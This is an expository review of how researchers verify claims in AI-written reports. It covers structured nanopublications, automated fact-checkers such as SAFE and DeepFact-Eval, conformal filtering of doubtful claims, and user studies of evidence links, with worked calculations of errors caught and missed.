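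The trastuzumab record is too broad, because doctors use the drug for breast cancers with high levels of a protein called HER2, not for breast cancer in general. To correct the assertion, an author has to find a term for that group of cancers in a shared vocabulary, or define one.

Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Nanopublication-based semantic publishing and reviewing*, tested whether researchers could formalise scientific claims. They invited researchers who already had experience with such technology to formalise one published claim each for a journal's special issue. The invited researchers fitted each claim into five slots: context, subject, qualifier, relation and object. One accepted claim reads "in humans (context), STX1B mutation (subject) frequently (qualifier) co-occurs with (relation) epilepsy (object)".

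The qualifiers have numerical meanings, which can make a claim more precise than its source. In an earlier example from the same team, a paper had found that a kind of stress affects a protein called Pgp in certain rat brain cells. The team chose the qualifier "generally", which means at least 90% of cases:

$$P(\text{Pgp expression is affected} \mid \text{the stress occurs in such a cell}) \geq 0.9$$

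The 90% was the team's best guess at how often the effect occurs. None of the five slots records how certain the researchers were.

Eighteen authors produced 15 formalised claims, with 24 guidance sessions over eight months. They had to create 26 of the 44 terms used in the claims. Publishing the 15 claims took 403 nanopublications, including definitions, reviews, replies, revisions and decisions.

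The authors rated how easy the work was from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). Understanding the idea scored 4.32, but filling in the slots scored about 3. The two software tools scored 3.30 and 2.76. Bucur and colleagues didn't report how many hours the authors spent. At least one person answered the anonymous questionnaire twice.

The evidence on quality is thinner. Authors rated their confidence in their own formalisations at an average of 4.0 out of 5. The researchers running the study were also the editors, and they accepted all 15. Participants were encouraged to review one another's work, and having to choose an exact relation helped in at least one exchange. A reviewer suggested "contributes to", but the author refused because the original paper had shown only a correlation. But the study had no comparison group, and nobody outside the project scored the results. One author also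 warned that people could formalise the same claim in several ways, which would make collections harder to combine. Bucur and colleagues reply that formal logic can in principle handle differences in form. That helps only if the versions are logically equivalent, and two authors who choose different contexts may have made different claims.

So technically minded authors with plenty of help can formalise a claim. An ordinary biologist would find it harder and has little reason to try, since journals don't ask for it. Clark and colleagues made a similar point in 2014, noting that earlier experiments with structured abstracts had faltered. Even Bucur's authors rated an ordinary readable version of the paper as much more important for visitors to see (4.68 out of 5) than the nanopublication itself (3.32).

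### Language models as authors and readers

*Publishing without Publishers* already mentioned "science bots" that would write nanopublications on their own. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that AI agents can now do much of the structuring that authors avoided, and that checking is now in short supply.

*AskChem* (2026) used programs to extract 2.4 million claims from the chemistry literature. Its records aren't nanopublications, but there are 30 times as many of them as in the current nanopublication network. Every claim has a type, a link to its source and an exact quotation. Users and programs can follow links from a claim to others that support, extend or contradict it, though there are only 171,342 of these links, or about one for every 14 claims. The system's checks establish that a claim can be traced to its source,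 but they don't establish that it is fully correct.

Other recent work tries to add information that a bare assertion leaves out. *Traxia* (2026), a publishing framework for AI agents, requires an ordered record of the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, which nanopublications don't capture. *Symposium* (2026) builds on micropublications and supplies software and prompts for communities of AI scientists. Balseiro's specification keeps the nanopublication format but adds relations such as "supports" and "disputes" between records. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) notes that these formats still lack a general account of a statement's standing, such as whether its publisher asserts it or only reports it.

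A model can fill in five slots in seconds, but it takes someone who knows the study to judge whether "generally" is fair and whether the study showed a cause or only a correlation. The hash and signature can be valid even if that judgment is wrong.

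## How accurately can experts and automated checkers judge single claims?

Most checkers work in four steps. Given claim (b), that the product's box since 1 July is 20% thinner than the previous one, a checker would:

1. write search queries, such as the product's name with "new box thickness"
2. retrieve pages, perhaps the supplier's notice, a trade article and an old specification
3. compare the claim with each page, and set the specification aside because it predates July
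4. give a verdict, usually "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence".

The search for evidence causes many of the mistakes. When a checker had to find its evidence in a full document store, its accuracy on the same claims was 11 to 31 points lower, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026). Letting the checker decide when to search again didn't recover the loss, because it introduced about as many wrong verdicts as it corrected. Better retrieval wouldn't fix everything, since on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, accuracy also fell a lot for claims whose cited pages were all present.

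### SAFE and what it cost

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and co-authors introduced in 2024, was an early checker of this kind. It splits an answer into atomic claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. It then runs five Google searches for each remaining claim and judges the claim from the result snippets.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested SAFE on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each claim, and SAFE agreed with the majority 84.5% of the time. Checking one biography took 28.7 minutes and cost $0.49. FActScore, which uses a single Wikipedia page, took 40 seconds and cost $0.02, but agreed with the majority only 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also built a checker that tries Wikipedia first, then runs one Google search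 for each claim Wikipedia doesn't support. It agreed with the majority 89.3% of the time, and checking a biography took seven minutes and cost $0.07, so most of SAFE's extra searches seem to have been unnecessary.

### Experts working alone

Claims in a biography are easy to check because one page often contains the evidence needed. Claims in a deep research report are harder to check, even for specialists. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students as experts in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each expert wrote research questions about an area in which they had published a first-author paper. Three deep research systems wrote reports answering the questions. Each expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking and judged about 40 sentences in each. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only about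 five experts.

The researchers hid 143 sentences with known answers among the rest, and the experts had to do well on these to receive full pay. Of these sentences, 23 were sound and 120 contained a planted error. In one, the researchers swapped the findings of two studies. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they called grit the "primary factor" in language learners' listening scores, though the original sentence listed it as one of several.

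Working alone, the experts got 87 out of 143 right (60.8%). They could choose "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory". If the study counted mixing up the last two as a mistake, some of their 56 mistakes were errors they caught but mislabeled. Huang and colleagues merged those two labels into "unsupported" when they scored checkers. They don't say explicitly whether they did the same for the experts, but they probably did, since the known answers are only "supported" or "unsupported".

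In that case the experts let many errors through. Only 23 of the hidden sentences were sound, so at most 23 of the 56 mistakes were false alarms. The other 33 or more were planted errors that an expert accepted:

$$\frac{56-23}{120} \approx 28\% \;\le\; \text{share of planted errors missed} \;\le\; \frac{56}{120} \approx 47\%$$

If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, an expert who checks a report with ten errors will miss three to five of them.

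The score is also hard to compare with a coin toss. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, well above the experts, but would be useless on a real report because they would flag every sentence. Because so few of the sentences were sound, the 60.8% is a poor measure of how often experts reject true ones.

### Experts auditing a checker

The same experts then did three rounds of auditing. In each round, a checking agent gave a verdict and a written argument for each claim. If the verdict differed from the current label, the expert compared the two arguments and changed the label only if the agent's case was stronger. The experts didn't know how good the agents were, and the researchers told them that both sides made mistakes.

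| Round | Agent the experts audited | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

By the end, the experts had 13 of the 143 wrong, so they missed at most 11% of the planted errors. The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, but the three audits together took about half as long as the first round.

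Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the team's own account, attributes the improvement to the difference between the two tasks. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor has two finished cases to compare.

In the first audit, the expert had been wrong and the agent right on 40 hidden claims, and the expert switched to the right answer on 32 of them. On the 23 claims where the expert had been right and the agent wrong, the expert switched to the wrong answer only four times. Both had been wrong on another 16 claims, all of which stayed wrong. Auditing can't correct a mistake that the expert and the agent share, which is why a better agent helped in every later round.

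The study had no group that reviewed claims a second time without seeing an agent's argument, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. The interface may also have helped, because it let experts jump from a claim to its place in the report.

### DeepFact's own checker

DeepFact-Eval, the checker in the last two audits, reads more than SAFE does. It uses the whole report as context, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if it still lacks evidence. With GPT-4.1 it was right on 83.4% of the 621 test sentences, compared with 55.9% for SAFE using the same model. Its lead over FIRE, the best of the older checkers, was 24.9 points.

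Huang and colleagues judged whole sentences rather than atomic claims, with the full report as context. They wanted to avoid errors from imperfect splitting, which Hu and colleagues had found to be common, and to keep the benchmark usable for future checkers that might split text differently. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or unresolved, the whole sentence gets that label.

This rule puts SAFE at a disadvantage because SAFE judges atomic claims, and one rejected claim fails the whole sentence. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of sound claims, independently of one another, it will reject a sound sentence containing five claims 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$). Huang and colleagues blame SAFE's poor result mainly on its reliance on snippets, which rarely contain all the evidence needed to check a technical sentence. The rule and the reliance on snippets probably both contributed.

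A more serious concern is that DeepFact-Eval influenced the labels it is scored against. In two of the three audits, experts revised the labels after reading its arguments, while SAFE had no such influence. The 27.5-point lead may therefore be somewhat too high, though many labels would have to be biased to account for all of it. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated audits can tune a benchmark to a checker's style of reasoning, and they plan regular rechecks by experts.

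Results on older datasets are less exposed to this problem. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels on 84.6% of the claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% of those from Factcheck-Bench. After reviewing the disagreements, Huang and colleagues raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. Some of the old labels were clearly wrong. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 has no link to breast cancer was labeled "true", although the cited study had found this only for the gene's common variants. But because the review covered only disagreements, claims that both the checker and the label got wrong still counted as correct, and the score could only go up.

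Experts often disagree about news as well. *NewsBench* (2026) measured their agreement on claims in AI-written news reports at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts can reasonably differ on how many states count as "most". Professional fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. They found the judge right, or at least defensible, in roughly 85% of cases. Agreement with experts can therefore understate how good a checker is, especially when the experts worked alone.

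### From accuracy to missed errors

A single accuracy figure doesn't tell a reader how many errors will get through. That takes two rates: the share of wrong claims that the checker catches, $c$, and the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, $f$. For a report with $N$ claims, of which $W$ are wrong,

$$\text{caught} = cW, \qquad \text{missed} = (1-c)W, \qquad \text{false alarms} = f(N-W)$$

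Suppose a report has 100 claims and 10 are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims will catch 8 errors, miss 2 and raise about 4.5 false alarms. The reader then has 12 or 13 flagged claims to review, nearly two-thirds of which are real errors. About 2% of the claims that pass are wrong, compared with 10% of all the claims in the report.

When a report has fewer errors, a larger share of the same checker's flags are mistaken. If only 2 of the 100 claims are wrong, it catches 1.6 of them and raises 4.9 false alarms on average, so about three in four flags are mistaken. A reader who keeps finding that flagged claims are fine may stop checking them.

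Huang and colleagues published the accuracy, precision and recall of their checkers, from which both rates can be calculated. The table applies these rates to the report with 10 errors, with the number of errors caught rounded to the nearest half. All the checkers except the last used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy on the benchmark | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 sound claims |
|---|---|---|---|
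| SAFE | 55.9% | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 2 | 1 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 5.5 | 10 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 7.5 | 11 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8 | 7 |

SAFE catches as many errors as the best checker, but does so by rejecting most of the report's claims. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang and colleagues turned into a checker, is more accurate than SAFE but accepts almost every claim, including about eight of the ten errors.

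The cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval checks ten related claims together, which cuts the cost from $1.16 to $0.21 per claim, or from $116 to $21 for this report. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor, and accuracy falls by only seven points, but the table shows that almost all of that drop comes from errors the checker now misses.

### Choosing which claims to check by hand

A deep research report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard one can take an expert hours, so people usually check only a sample. Suppose that a report has 200 claims, 10 of them wrong, and a reader checks 30 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is

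$$1 - \frac{\binom{190}{30}}{\binom{200}{30}} \approx 81\%$$

On average, however, the sample contains only $30 \times \frac{10}{200} = 1.5$ of the 10 errors. A random check can reasonably show whether a report has a problem, but it leaves most of the errors in place. The 81% also assumes that the reader recognises every error in the sample. At the rates implied for DeepFact's experts working alone, the reader would spot only about one of the 1.5.

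Finding one error doesn't help much in finding others. In biographies that GPT-4o wrote, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and almost none between errors in claims further apart.

Checking the claims that a checker flags is more efficient than checking a random sample. On the same 200 claims, the checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims would flag about 17 or 18, of which 8 are real errors. A reader who checks only those claims does less work than with the random sample and can find five times as many errors. The reader could spend the remaining time on a few unflagged claims, since any errors the checker missed are in the unflagged group.

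Huang and colleagues combined risk with importance when they chose sentences for their experts. They graded each claim from 5, for a claim the report's main conclusion can't do without, down to 1, for something irrelevant. Each grade then got a quota. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from grade 5, 35% from grade 4, 20% from grade 3, 5% from grade 2 and none from grade 1. Within a grade, the chance of picking claim $j$ is

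$$\Pr(j) = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where the weight $w_j$ is 1 if an automatic checker passed the claim and some larger number, $\rho$, if it didn't. Suppose that a grade contains 20 passed claims and 4 flagged ones, and $\rho$ is 3. The chance that the first pick is a flagged claim is 12 in 32, or 38%, compared with 17% if all claims had equal weight.

In the retailer's report, claim (d) would be grade 5 because the conclusion depends on it. Claim (c), about the product page, would probably be grade 3. A purely random check would be equally likely to select either claim.

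Estimating the report's overall error rate from a sample chosen this way requires correcting for the sampling weights. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of DeepFact's test claims were unsupported. The rate for all claims in those reports is probably lower, because the sampling favoured claims that looked wrong.

### Dropping doubtful claims

Conformal filtering removes doubtful claims from a text automatically, and it comes with a statistical guarantee about what is left. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method for language models. For an agent's reports it would work like this:

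1. Collect some past reports, split them into claims and have people label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. One option is to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how often the claim reappears.
3. For each past report, find the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim.
4. Sort these cut-offs and pick one high enough for the target.
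5. In each new report, delete every claim that scores below it.

With $n$ past reports and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off to pick is number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in order of size. For 19 past reports and an error rate of 10%, this is the 18th smallest of the 19. If the new report is the same kind of report as the old ones, its own cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that the 18th is high enough is therefore at least 18 in 20, which gives

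$$P(\text{every claim left in the report is true}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

A target of 90% means that, on average, at least nine in ten reports have no false claims left after filtering. This is much stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true. When Mohri and Hashimoto applied the filter to biographies written by GPT-4, the share of biographies with no false claims rose from under a third to about 80%, but the filter removed roughly half of all claims.

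Stricter targets remove far more claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested a 95% target with two small models on questions that need several rounds of search. Between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers met the standard, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims. Between 49% and 90% of the answers were left empty, and these counted as meeting the standard because they contained nothing false.

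This makes the guarantee much weaker for someone reading the answers that remain. In the worst case, only 9.7% of answers had anything left in them. At least 2.8% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim. Empty answers contain no claims, so at least 29% of the answers a reader would see had an unsupported one, despite the 95% target. The filtering is harsh partly because there was little data. With 30 labelled answers and a 95% target, the formula picks the 30th of 30 cut-offs, so the worst answer determines the cut-off for all the others.

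The guarantee also holds only while new reports resemble the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, used claims written by GPT-4 to set the cut-off, then applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of answers with no false claims could drop below the target, most clearly on maths problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled data brought the share back up, but left many more answers empty. A retailer that upgraded its agent would therefore need to label a new set of reports before relying on the filter again.

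The basic filter also scores each claim separately, so it could delete (a), the rise in returns, and keep (d), the explanation for that rise. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem. Even when the filter deletes the right claims, the reader never learns that the report contained them. Marking low-scoring claims as doubtful would be more useful to someone who intends to check the report.

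## Do links between claims and evidence help people check faster or better?

DeepFact's experts caught more errors once they could compare a checker's written argument with their own verdict. Most readers get less help, such as a link from a sentence to a passage or a list of claims with the evidence beside each one. Researchers have tested these aids with patients, law students, NASA researchers and paid annotators. The aids usually saved time and sometimes helped people catch errors, but there is little evidence so far that they change what people do with a text.

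### Speed

The simplest aid links a single value to its place in a table. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called SymGen. The model receives data in named fields and writes a field's name wherever its value belongs, for example `visitor.city` instead of "Portland" in a report on a basketball game. A program then fills in the values, much as *bind* does in VeriGraph, and a reader who hovers over "Portland" sees which field it came from. In a study, the links cut readers' average time to verify a text by 20%.

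The links have to point to the right field, but a table of basketball statistics may contain the number 30 many times. A program that simply searched the table for matching values picked the right field less than half the time. Three of the researchers judged SymGen's references to be right more than 99% of the time. However, MIT News' *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (2024) warns that a reader may not notice when the model has cited the wrong variable.

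In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise medical notes, split each summary into claims and match each claim to a passage in the note. Hovering over a claim highlights the matching passage. The researchers recruited 21 people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, and analysed the answers of 20. Each person answered eight questions about notes and their summaries, four with the links and four without. An answer took 1.4 minutes on average with the links and 2.5 minutes without.

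How long a linked claim takes to check also depends on how closely it follows the source. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) took answers made up mostly of direct quotations and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in three ways: as a paraphrase, as a shorter answer that still followed from the quotations, and as a fuller answer with added information. They also tested search snippets, Google's Gemini, and GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards. They timed 31 annotators as they judged whether the cited passages fully supported each sentence in answers to 480 questions.

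Paraphrases took over 40% longer to check than quotations, although both drew on the same sources. GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards were the slowest to check, taking up to three times as long as quotations. Their sentences had 3.1 citations each on average, compared with 1.2 for the quoted answers. But the number of citations can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini's sentences had only one each and still took longer to check than any of the rewritten answers.

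Quotations are quick to check partly because they leave the reader to work out the answer. When one question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave four quotations about the films and their directors but never said yes or no. The shorter rewrite said "No" and gave the directors' nationalities. The annotators generally found answers that relied less on quotation more useful, but found less support for them. Citations fully supported only 43% of sentences in the GPT-4 answers that had citations added afterwards.

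For claim (b), this suggests quoting the supplier's sentence about the 20%, if the notice has one. If the notice gives only the two thicknesses, the record could quote both and show the subtraction. However, the experiment measured how quickly annotators reached a verdict, not how often they were right, so it can't show that people check quotations more accurately.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for debt collection cases in Los Angeles. The court files averaged about 55 pages, longer than the documents in any of the other studies. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant hasn't responded, so nobody on the other side points out defects in the claim. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

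The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, and gave them up to ten minutes per case. For each requirement on the checklist, the assistant showed a verdict ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"), a short explanation and the quotations or tables it relied on. Students could open the original page with the quotation highlighted. Students with the assistant spent an average of 12.8 seconds less on each requirement, or 25.9% less time.

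### Errors caught

Links improved accuracy most in the study of medical notes. Half the questions in that study concerned summaries in which GPT-4 had made a real error, such as contradicting the note or adding something the note didn't say. Participants had to select every correct option out of five, so a guess would succeed about 3% of the time. They correctly answered 70% of the questions about summaries with errors when they had links (28 of 40), compared with 12.5% when they didn't (5 of 40).

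People without the links were as confident in their answers as people with them, although seven in eight of their answers were wrong. They evidently didn't notice that the summary and the note disagreed.

The size of the gain is due in large part to the task. The answer to each of these questions depended on an error in the summary, and a typical note was only about 300 words long, so a link could take the reader straight to the sentence that contradicted the summary. A missing link was also a clue. When experts had corrected the summaries and links beforehand, participants answered 90% of questions correctly with the links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

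Medical reviewers judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, found slight differences in meaning in 18, and rejected 12. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make readers trust a false claim more. Correcting one summary and its links typically took an expert 10 to 25 minutes, so preparing flawless links for a long report would take a lot of work.

In the court trial, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The table shows how often the students judged each requirement correctly, how often the assistant did so on its own, and how much time it saved them.

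| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim came in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
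| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Each group made 1,428 decisions on requirements, 89 of them about real defects. The published rates imply that students without the assistant missed about 22 defects and wrongly rejected about 144 sound requirements, while students with it missed about 14 and wrongly rejected about 76. The assistant prevented false alarms by showing students evidence they had overlooked, or by telling them that the requirement was met.

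The trial can't separate the effect of the assistant's quotations from that of its verdicts, because no group saw only one of them. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students with the assistant about 94%. A student who copied every verdict without opening any quotations would have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that students made with the assistant.

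The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so they weren't simply copying it. But they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right. Running out of time can't explain much of the gain, because the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied, and most of the mistakes by students working alone were wrong rejections.

Breaking the review into requirements can't explain the gain either, because both groups had the same checklist. The researchers suspect that the checklist improved everyone's accuracy. In one random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The students on their own rejected such cases fairly often. But they had more than twice as much time per case as the court's attorneys, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference.

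Links can also show how one step of a calculation depends on another. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school maths problems. One group read the steps as ordinary text. The others used one of three interactive formats: text that appeared a step at a time, lines of simplified code, or a diagram that joined each value to the values it came from. Students who read ordinary text found the faulty step 66.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for the first two formats and 85.2% for the diagram.

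In the same study, students correctly judged whether a solution was right 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with the diagram. This measure is less useful because nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. Finding the faulty step is a fairer test because the student has to know where the error is.

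The diagram may not explain all of this result, because the interactive formats also summarised the problem and gave each variable its own colour, and the study didn't test these features separately. Students using the interactive formats were a few seconds faster on average, but no difference in time between any two formats was statistically significant. The paper also reports identical overall test results for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, but the separate comparisons with plain text still favour the interactive formats. Experiments with argument maps test a similar idea on reasoning in ordinary prose.

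Access to the evidence is less useful when a claim goes beyond it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people checked an article about the film industry against a table of 1,724 films. They could sort and filter the table, build charts, and use an automatic checker and an AI chat. Six claims in the article had known answers. Participants were right in 42 of 45 verdicts on the true claims but only 15 of 29 on the misleading ones, slightly better than the automatic checker's 12.

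Most of the mistakes concerned the claim that dramas have the highest average rating and that audiences therefore universally prefer serious stories. The first part is correct, and a chart of the ratings confirms it, but the chart can't establish the second part. Claim (d) has the same weakness. The study had no group without the tools, so it doesn't show whether they improved anyone's judgement. But the tools clearly weren't enough to expose a bad inference, even to participants who were mostly experienced with data and rated their confidence at 6.35 out of 7 on average.

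### Trust and behaviour

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of claim-level structure. It compared two ways of showing the evidence behind an AI model's answers about scientific papers. In the ordinary version, users could click a highlighted sentence in an answer to see the exact source text. The PaperTrail version split both the answer and the papers into claims and matched them. It showed which of the papers' relevant claims the answer included, which it left out, and the papers' evidence for each.

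Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with each version. One draft compared four papers on the exploration of Mars, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. Participants could ask the model questions while they worked, and afterward they rated the model and the software on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
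|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Confidence in their own edits and text | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |
| Reliance on the AI's draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |

So PaperTrail made people more sceptical of the model, but they kept about as much of its draft. The researchers calculated reliance from the amount of editing:

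$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{length of the longer version}}$$

The formula ignores most common words, such as "the". If the draft and the final text each have 200 remaining words and the participant replaces 50 of them, reliance is 0.75.

This measures how much people changed the draft. Someone who checked every claim and found nothing to change would score 1, and so would someone who accepted the draft without looking at the evidence. Someone who rewrote the draft for style but kept every false claim would get a low score. The study didn't count the errors people caught, so the result doesn't show that PaperTrail failed to help them catch errors.

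The PaperTrail study doesn't show that lower trust was an improvement either. Trust should fall if a model's answers are poor, but PaperTrail also listed in red the claims that an answer left out. Any short answer about four long papers will leave out many claims, so the list could have made even a good answer look bad.

The study conditions gave PaperTrail little chance to change behaviour. The researchers asked participants to aim for about 20 minutes per task. Participants waited about 90 seconds for an answer to a new question, though answers to prewritten questions appeared at once. More than half mentioned the time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Others found the screen cluttered, and one could read only a line or two at a time on a laptop.

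The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study because they had rushed through without using the system, typed gibberish, or said that delays had kept them from engaging with the information. Excluding them makes sense for a test of the design, but it means the results come from the people most willing to put up with slow software. An ordinary reader will probably stop opening evidence that loads slowly.

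Outside experiments, people also decide whether to check at all. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 adults in the United States in May 2025. They asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they checked AI output. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. About 24% said they rarely or never checked.

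These figures probably overstate how much careful checking people do. People described their own habits, and "checking" can mean anything from rereading a reply to tracing its sources. A quarter of the 890 said they compared the output with other sources, such as search results or the pages the AI had cited. Nobody asked them directly about this, so others may do it too.

About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for a suspicious result will miss errors that look plausible. This can easily happen, as the patients who read medical notes without links felt no less sure of their wrong answers. A report that marks (b) as unsupported gives the reader a reason to check it, even though "20% thinner" looks reasonable.

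Common reasons people gave for not checking were that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would take up the time they were trying to save. When shown sample notices, respondents liked reminders to verify results but disliked being told that AI makes mistakes. Some wanted to know how to check quickly. An evidence link could help with that, but the survey didn't test whether people would use one.

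### When the structure helped

Links saved the most time when they spared people a search. In the court trial, they saved 30% to 34% of the time on the four requirements that meant looking through several pages for a particular fact, but only 7% on proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, which is usually in one place. The trial paper also describes an earlier experiment by Nielsen and co-authors with 206 law students. AI highlighting in legal complaints, which showed the students where to look, cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

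Links helped people catch errors when the evidence made the conflict obvious and the task required a definite answer. The patients had to choose the correct statements about a note, and the maths students had to name the faulty step. PaperTrail's users only had to improve a draft, so they could finish without checking any particular claim. Most people who read a retailer's report don't have to check any particular claim either. A manager who must approve each claim before ordering new boxes has more reason to open the evidence than one who only skims the conclusion.

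The evidence for linking claims to passages is stronger than the evidence for splitting a text into small claims. In the medical study, the plain version had neither links nor marked claims, so the gain could have come from either. In the court trial, both groups worked through the same list of requirements, so the trial did not test whether having such a list helps. Only PaperTrail compared matched claims with ordinary links to source text, and it found lower trust and usability with matched claims but no significant change in editing. Showing whether the splitting itself helps would require an experiment in which two groups check the same report, with the same passages and planted errors, but one group gets links by sentence and the other by atomic claim.

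## Which errors survive when every claim is checked separately?

Suppose that in the week the new box came in, the retailer also extended its return period from 14 days to 30. Returns still rose from 4.0% to 5.2%, so (a) is true, and (b) and (c) are unaffected. But the evidence no longer supports (d), that the thinner box caused the rise, because customers with twice as long to change their minds might have returned more of the product whatever box it came in. If the agent's report doesn't mention the longer return period, a reader who opened every evidence link would find nothing wrong.

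The orders table could help show whether the longer return period explains the rise. Customers returned 234 of July's 4,500 orders. If 54 of those returns came after day 14, the other 180 came within the old period. That is 4.0% of orders, the same rate as in June, so the longer period could account for the whole rise. But a checker would find no reason in (a), (b) or (c) to count returns by day.

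### Why the score doesn't move

Factual precision is an average over separate verdicts, so reordering the claims doesn't change it. Joining two claims with "therefore" doesn't change it either, unless the splitter extracts the connection as a separate claim. Omitted facts get no verdict, so even a checker that judged every claim correctly would score a fully supported report at 100%, whether or not the report mentions the longer return period.

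*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also notes that a logically sound claim can mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. This matters less for arithmetic. One system in the survey, VeriFin, uses a logic solver to test financial claims against filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted 6 to 92.

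Small error rates also build up over an argument. Suppose that a conclusion needs five premises, each right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If each of an argument's five premises is 95% likely to hold but their errors aren't independent, the chance that all five hold is between 75% (no two ever fail together) and 95% (they always fail together). The inference can also fail. If it is sound nine times out of ten and all the errors are independent, the whole argument holds about 70% of the time. A report could therefore have support for 95% of its premises while about three in ten of its five-premise arguments fail. The conclusion of a failed argument may still be true, but the report hasn't established it.

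### Accurate findings, doubtful conclusions

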